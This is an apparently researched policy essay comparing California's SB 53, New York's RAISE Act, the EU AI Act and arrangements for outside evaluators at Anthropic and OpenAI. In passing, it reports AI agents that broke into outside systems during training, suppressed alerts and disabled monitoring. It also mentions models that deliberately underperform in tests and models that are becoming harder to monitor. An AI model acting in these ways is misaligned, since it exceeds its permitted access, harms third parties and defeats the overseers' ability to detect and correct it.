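A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its framework. This makes specific promises riskier than vague ones, because a developer that promises to run a named test before every release breaks the law by skipping it, while one that promises to test "where appropriate" can argue that the test wasn't appropriate.

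Developers can also change the framework. They have 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so a company could apparently relax a safeguard, release a model and tell the public almost a month later.

The model report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to list every test the company ran, so readers cannot tell how many tests failed, just as doctors could not see how many drug trials had failed. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A report that left out failed tests might well count as misleading, but someone would first have to find out about them. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company whose model deliberately underperformed in its tests would probably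 not be liable for reporting the scores.

Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In the European drug case, PTC had to persuade the regulator, and then a court, that publishing specific passages would cause harm. Under SB 53, the developer first decides what to withhold, and the state would have to challenge that decision afterwards.

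### Summaries of internal use

A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so under this definition OpenAI did not have to publish a report on it.

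For internal models, SB 53 relies instead on the confidential summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version would have made risk assessments of these models public, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

Large developers must send a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Kwon and Casper note that if a company assesses a model in January and then fine-tunes it daily, its capabilities could be very different by March, even though no single change seemed large enough to report. The summary also omits the data and methods an official would need to judge the assessment's quality.

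Developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their frameworks must explain how they assess this risk, but SB 53 doesn't require a minimum number of assessments or specific tests. A company that rarely assesses its internal models will have little to summarise, and it can stay ignorant of some risks without breaking the law.

It is also unclear what the state does with the summaries. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, and allows it to pass those reports and reports from employees to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. It does not expressly require the office to review the summaries of internal use, or expressly allow it to pass them on. Officials may still read them carefully, but the law requires no response to a worrying one.

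### Finding the companies the law covers

The threshold of 10^26 operations includes those used for any fine-tuning after the original training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve its programming skills. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 now applies. If only employees use the model, nobody outside the company can see that the model has passed the threshold.

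The state could use a company's computing records to settle whether SB 53 covers it, but may not be able to get them. Kwon and Casper describe this circular problem, in which the state can demand facts such as training compute only once it has established that the law applies. California does not require developers to register, so it depends on companies to recognise that SB 53 covers them, or on officials to work it out.

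The legislature anticipated part of this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General write rules on the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but the final law leaves changes to the legislature.

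In practice, the circular problem matters less for the best-known companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly large frontier developers, and any company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will struggle to hide that it is developing one. It is harder for California to learn about less familiar companies, or to find out which models the familiar ones are running internally and what those models can do.

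New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same rules on frameworks and internal use as California's law, but it also requires large frontier developers operating in the state to register. They must file a disclosure statement through an online portal by that date and renew it every two years, or sooner if they transfer ownership of a model or the information changes materially. According to the National Law Review, there is a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for some failures to file and for false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to have to register, so the penalty alone is a weak reason to comply. A company that operates openly in New York would still find it hard to stay off the register for long, because officials can check the register against the companies they already know about.

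New York will still depend on quarterly summaries for information about companies' internal models, because companies register themselves and not those models. Under current guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so officials might not learn until 30 April about a change that a company makes on 1 January.

New York is also building more capacity to examine what it receives. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust will administer the law. The Paypers reports that the office will review companies' frameworks with a Binghamton University research centre that has $55 million in donations and capital. Fines for repeat offenders are higher than California's, at up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

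### The first year

Under SB 53, companies can now be fined for breaking promises in their published frameworks. This is a larger change than any increase in the number of frameworks, because the major developers were already publishing them, according to the law's preamble, although not all gave enough detail. The number published is therefore a poor measure of what the law achieved.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it had complied because it interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, though it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The group could make the allegation because both the framework and the report on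 the model were public. But outsiders could not easily determine whether the model had that degree of autonomy, because OpenAI had run the relevant tests.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. Bonta is also using the older laws to ask a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

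The complaint also shows how little the state can see. Bonta wrote that the extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". Some of what he did know came from OpenAI itself, which reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company spokesperson quoted by CBS News said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab had found. The court has not ruled on the allegations. Whatever it decides, other developers may conclude that a candid report about their internal models could become evidence against them, since SB 53 does not guarantee lower penalties for candour.

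Official statistics are not yet available. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Both summaries will combine the cases and leave out identifying details.

Two policy reports in late 2026 nevertheless judged SB 53 a reasonable beginning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It finds that California still has to decide important matters, such as how much detail a framework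 needs and how officials should sort incident reports. The state must also get better at evaluating models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, the report concludes. Some of its writers had worked on the 2025 report that inspired SB 53, so they were partly assessing their own approach.

*Trust but Verify* says the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Critics say SB 53 does not go that far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute supports the critics, because it gives no agency routine power to inspect a company or test its models. The Attorney General can obtain internal documents in a lawsuit, but needs some reason to bring one.

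Newsom, who had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", proposed stronger rules two days after the state sued OpenAI. His recommendations would have the state set minimum safety standards and let it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also require independent testing and let the state limit how far companies use AI to design its successors. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could do this by capping the computing power that AI systems use for AI research. To enforce such a cap, California would need regular, reliable figures on activity inside companies' data centres, which the current summaries don't have to include. The proposals still need the legislature's approval.

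### Burden, secrecy and unread documents

Several business groups opposed SB 53 or asked for changes, although Anthropic supported it. Part of the industry's wider objection is to the number of state laws. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide and that one or two large states should not set policy for the whole country. Developers will face several sets of rules in 2027, with different deadlines for reporting incidents and, in Illinois, a later requirement for independent audits.

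SB 53 limits this burden. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to write a framework, and they can put the required information in a model report they already publish. The law also overrides new city and county rules on the same risks. Where other states have similar laws, the extra work is smaller because a company can use much the same framework in each state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites laws and bills in several states as signs of an emerging consensus around published frameworks.

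Trade secrets are a more serious concern when the state demands technical detail. In December 2025 xAI sued California over another law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53, by contrast, does not require developers to publish their training data and allows redactions, which protects trade secrets but makes developers' reports harder to check.

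Safety frameworks can be useful even though most people will never read one. Low readership is another objection to disclosure, and it is partly why the federal government abolished its disclosure list for hospital software, which clinicians seldom used. But just by comparing two public documents, the Midas Project raised a question that OpenAI had to answer, and customers or journalists can benefit from such work without repeating it.

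This reply is weaker for the internal-use summaries, because only one office receives them and the public cannot read them. If that office lacks the time or expertise to question a summary, the company can meet the requirement without making anyone safer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) asks more broadly whether disclosure rules are adequate for catastrophic risks at all. It found SB 53 only partly or vaguely aligned with the ten governance principles it used. Giving officials the underlying data, as Kwon and Casper suggest, would help them more than sending additional summaries, provided the state also kept the data secure and hired people who could interpret it.

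### What employees can report

Employees can tell the state things that their company has left out of its official documents. On 4 June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that not all companies could be relied on to share what they knew about risks. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except their employers. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

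The signatories wanted an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and the freedom to go public if no such process existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. It added that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors. The signatories had partly accepted this point by agreeing to use a confidential process first if companies created one.

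SB 53 grants some of these requests. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and may not punish the employee for it. The report can concern a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with directors, though directors do not receive reports that accuse them.

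An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in how the company treated them. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because managers rarely write down that they fired someone for contacting the authorities.

The main limitation of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of legal violations.

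Suppose an engineer who builds a company's consumer products learns that the company has switched off monitoring of its internal agents. If the company promised constant monitoring in its framework, switching it off may violate SB 53, and the general law should protect the engineer who reports it. But if the company promised only "appropriate" oversight, there may be no violation to report, and the engineer could see a serious danger and still lack clear protection. The 2024 letter described this gap. Vague frameworks therefore make fines less likely and also make it riskier for many employees to speak up.

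Whistleblower protection also varies by state. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions, according to Kwon and Casper. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes Connecticut's approach as narrower and focused on whistleblowers and internal reporting.

Even a well-protected employee will report a fact only if they recognise that it matters and are willing to risk their career over it. Boeing's authorised representatives apparently never told the FAA about the ten-second simulator test. Safety staff at an AI company may face a similar choice about whether to report a disappointing test result, often with much of their pay in company shares. California's Attorney General can act on a tip, but cannot count on receiving one about every serious problem.

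## The European Union's power to demand files and test models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand the documents behind developers' risk assessments and test their models, whereas California receives summaries of such assessments. The Commission's AI Office uses these EU powers to supervise the developers of general-purpose models, and keeps most of what it receives confidential.

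### Who receives which documents

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official text of the law, normally requires any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it for three audiences. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, but the AI Office gets this file only if it asks. The developer must also tell companies that want to build the model into their own products what the model can and cannot do. Finally, it must publish a summary of its training data for the public, which must list the main data collections, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*.

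Developers of free and open-source models do not have to write the first two documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, partly because many products may depend on one model. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission is reviewing this threshold, which is a tenth of California's.

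Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission of each one, evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. These notifications give the Commission a list of models, whereas New York's register will list only companies. The list may not include models used only inside a company, though Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those developed and used solely for scientific research.

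### What goes into a model report

The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. Its safety chapter requires developers of models with systemic risk to send the AI Office a model report.

| Part of the report | What the developer must include |
|---|---|
| Reasons for release | Why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what would make that judgement invalid |
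| Tests | Methods, scoring and results, the access and resources evaluators had, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Safeguards | What protections it has put in place, and their limitations |
| Outside assessments | Available reports from external evaluators, or the reason it did not use any |

These details would show the AI Office how thorough a red team's testing was. The samples let officials read some of the model's answers for themselves, but five is a small number. If a model does something dangerous in 10% of test runs, the chance that five random samples include none of those runs is 0.9^5, or 59%. The office would need 29 samples to bring that chance below 5%. It can ask for more, but it has little reason to if the first five look unremarkable.

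The developer must send the report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so the report explains a decision the developer has already made.

Developers must update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds, for instance because new tools have made the model more capable. If a developer plans such a change itself, it must finish updating the report before making the change. A similar rule might have led Boeing to correct its outdated safety assessment of the 737 MAX, but only if its engineers had recognised that their redesign mattered. Developers must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

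Documentation is less detailed for models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper note that the main document for these models is the developer's safety framework, which does not include test results for particular models.

### Signing the Code, or finding another way to comply

A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under its guidelines, the Commission will then focus on whether the company keeps to the Code, and may take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. Signing does not guarantee that the Commission will find the company compliant. Only a formal European standard can create a legal presumption of compliance, and developers can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes one.

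A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The guidelines suggest comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the differences. They also warn that the developer may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

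### From a request to a fine

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It normally starts with a request for information, which must state its purpose, what the developer must provide and the deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission's scientific panel issues a formal alert about systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or other means, including source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them.

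The Commission can then require the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order steps to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU, according to SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024). The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, where the company can offer its own remedy.

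The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. With the 5% chance of detection used earlier, the expected fine would be up to €30 million, enough to deter that company from omitting a safeguard that costs €10 million. Fines can therefore deter companies even when detection is unlikely, if the Commission is willing to impose fines close to the maximum.

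### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the news site Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission sent one set of questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had been in close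 contact with them for months.

The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. Companies had been required to publish one since August 2025, and anyone could check whether they had. Even so, Euractiv had found that many developers published few details or none. Sponsors of drug trials had likewise missed deadlines that anyone could check.

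The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer them, but the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

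Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A request for information can at least prompt a company to search its records.

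The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

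### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Formal proceedings would raise the question of whether the Act applies to models that a company is still testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it covers these breaches, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

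The Commission can also point to the duty of developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that reading, the Commission would be enforcing duties that apply to a developer because of its released models, even if the agents ran on an unreleased one. If the Commission's view does not prevail, its strongest powers may not cover the internal models that outsiders know least about.

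### Staff and testing capacity

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. The FAA office that supervised Boeing's certification staff was about the same size, with 45 people, and oversaw only one manufacturer.

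Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes one explanation for the difference: the AI Office needs specialists with European citizenship who are willing to move to Brussels.

The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including work on evaluating agents.

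The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would let officials write questions that developers have not seen and so could not have trained their models to answer. But if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions as they arrive. The Commission could avoid this by holding a copy of the weights, but that would give thieves another place to steal them from.

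### What confidentiality costs

The AI Office keeps model reports confidential, so developers can include details that would be too dangerous to publish. The office can therefore receive a fuller account of a model than Californians can read in a public report. Officials must legally protect any trade secrets in the reports they receive.

But researchers do not see the full account. The Code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Researchers are therefore in a similar position to the doctors who prescribed antidepressants while the FDA held the unfavourable trial results. The AI Office has 40 safety staff and many reports to read, so it may miss a flaw in a developer's test that an outside specialist would notice. The European Medicines Agency eventually began publishing companies' clinical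 reports, with redactions, and the AI Office could do something similar with older model reports.

Deployers also receive little under these rules. If a hospital buys a program that uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records, the model's developer must give information to the software company, but not to the hospital. Even the software company may not get the test results, because the Act's minimum list includes intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, but not evaluation scores. The company does have a right to a "good understanding" of the model's limitations, which it could use to argue for more information.

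The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems will require developers to give deployers information, including on accuracy. Verdict reports that the rules will apply to most of these systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028. Until then, a hospital has to negotiate for the information or test the system itself.

### Objections from companies and critics

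Meta's Joel Kaplan objected in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed it, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that exposing trade secrets or slowing approvals could hold back AI development in Europe. The concern about trade secrets is stronger in Europe than in California because European officials can ask for source code as well as a summary. Confidentiality rules forbid officials to disclose trade secrets, but they cannot make leaked information secret again.

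The burden on developers is harder to judge. The most demanding duties apply only to models with systemic risk, whose developers already test them and record the results. Much of the extra work is explaining those results to officials and keeping the explanations up to date. Smaller developers have fewer people to do this, which is one reason the threshold for systemic risk matters.

Critics object that developers still have too much control over the evidence. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But each developer chooses the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify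 claims about computing power and test results, and to use all of its powers, including fines and removal from the market.

The AI Office can test a model independently, which partly answers this criticism, but it first needs a reason to test that model for that risk. A developer's report that is complete and plausible but wrong will not provide one. The office has therefore opened other channels for information, including a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems. An employee who knows that a test went badly could tell officials which file to request.

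## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An assessor who works inside an AI company can come across problems that nobody outside had thought to ask about, whereas the EU's AI Office has to know which file to request. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators access close to an employee's. By December, both companies had agreed terms with some evaluators, though OpenAI's terms were much narrower than its promise.

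### What each level of access can show

An assessor's access determines which claims about a safeguard the assessor can check.

| Access | What an assessor can learn | What this can show about a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released model responds to ordinary users and to attacks | That it fails against a particular attack |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks its answers | How much harm it could be preventing |
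| Internal records and test data | Which tests the company ran, which unreleased models exist, what monitoring has caught | Whether it works in daily use |
| Interviews with staff | What people know but have not written down | Whether staff follow the procedure, and where to look for weaknesses |

Suppose a released model gives useful answers to only 1 of 100 dangerous questions about biology. An assessor with public access can't tell whether safeguards blocked the other 99 answers or the model didn't know them. If a version without safeguards answers 70 of the questions, the safeguards are blocking most of the dangerous answers the model could give, and anyone who stole the model's weights could remove those safeguards. If it answers only 2, the model is not yet capable enough for the safeguards to matter much.

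OpenAI gave METR (2026) a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for METR's June 2026 evaluation. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access helps an evaluator measure what a model can do. To find out whether OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaving agents in practice, METR would also have needed records of what the agents did and which alarms went off.

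Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how internal documents can add detail that a public version lacks. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

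METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic's judgement.

Interviews can reveal things that nobody recorded, but staff may be mistaken. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures measure different things, since programmers can work much faster without speeding up model improvement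 by the same factor. An evaluator who had only the interviews might have greatly overestimated how much model improvement had sped up.

### Government tests before release

Government institutes in Britain and the United States were testing unreleased models well before 2026. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes their first joint evaluation, published in November 2024, which tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also used jailbreaks to obtain "answers that should have been prevented".

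These tests depend on the companies' consent. The US institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered testing before and after release, but it could not block a release because of the results. Companies can also decide how early to provide a model, whether to switch off its safeguards and how much to explain about its training. If testers receive a model a few days before launch, they may find a serious problem but have no time to investigate it.

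OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Access to the final candidates helps avoid the problem with the 737 MAX, whose safety assessment described an earlier design. OpenAI said it reported outside findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

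Private evaluators worked on similar terms. OpenAI says external assessments of GPT-5 covered deception, the ability to act autonomously for long periods and offensive hacking, among other risks. Such tests can catch a dangerous ability before public release, but they come too late to prevent harm during training, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

### The promises of September 2026

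On 12 September Dario Amodei called on frontier AI companies to give evaluators continuing, employee-like access and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess the training process as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal in full.

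Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations, published an open letter that set out what would make such an arrangement credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for:

- independent evaluators with full editorial control, no significant other business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings
- several evaluation organisations at each company, with different expertise and freedom to disagree in public
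- openness about methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only for narrow reasons and within a time limit
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- access equal to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff

More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's members include METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Evaluators were therefore helping to write the conditions for their own work, and they benefit from wider access. But the conditions would also require them to disclose conflicts of interest and turn down some paid work.

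On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which would test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so whether Faculty meets the forum's first condition depends on how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reports, and no settled way to fund their work.

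### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. As recently as 5 October, the people said, the companies wanted strict editorial control for fear that reports would reveal trade secrets.

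Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. The companies may still have asked for more control in earlier drafts, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

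METR had already worked under tighter terms for its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. METR disclosed this requirement in the post but did not say whether OpenAI had used it to change anything.

METR and Redwood Research had more freedom, though not complete independence, when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first offered two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had accepted the original schedule, they would have written their report without some of the evidence.

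OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that they had made decisions about drafting and redaction partly out of concern that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents.

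### Anthropic's three levels

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Employees can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They are not allowed to share customers' data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

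Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top level adds employee-like access to those publication rights, and METR was the only evaluator at that level in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was at the lowest level, so its arrangement did not meet the forum's condition of full editorial control.

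Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms improve on the June terms because the company can no longer suppress a finding by refusing to approve the report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges objects that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR can publish its findings, but it cannot penalize Anthropic for ignoring them or ending the arrangement. Its influence depends on whether customers, investors or officials respond to what it publishes.

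### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face breach. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors would get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models. The table combines details from ITPro, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

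| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the quality of monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
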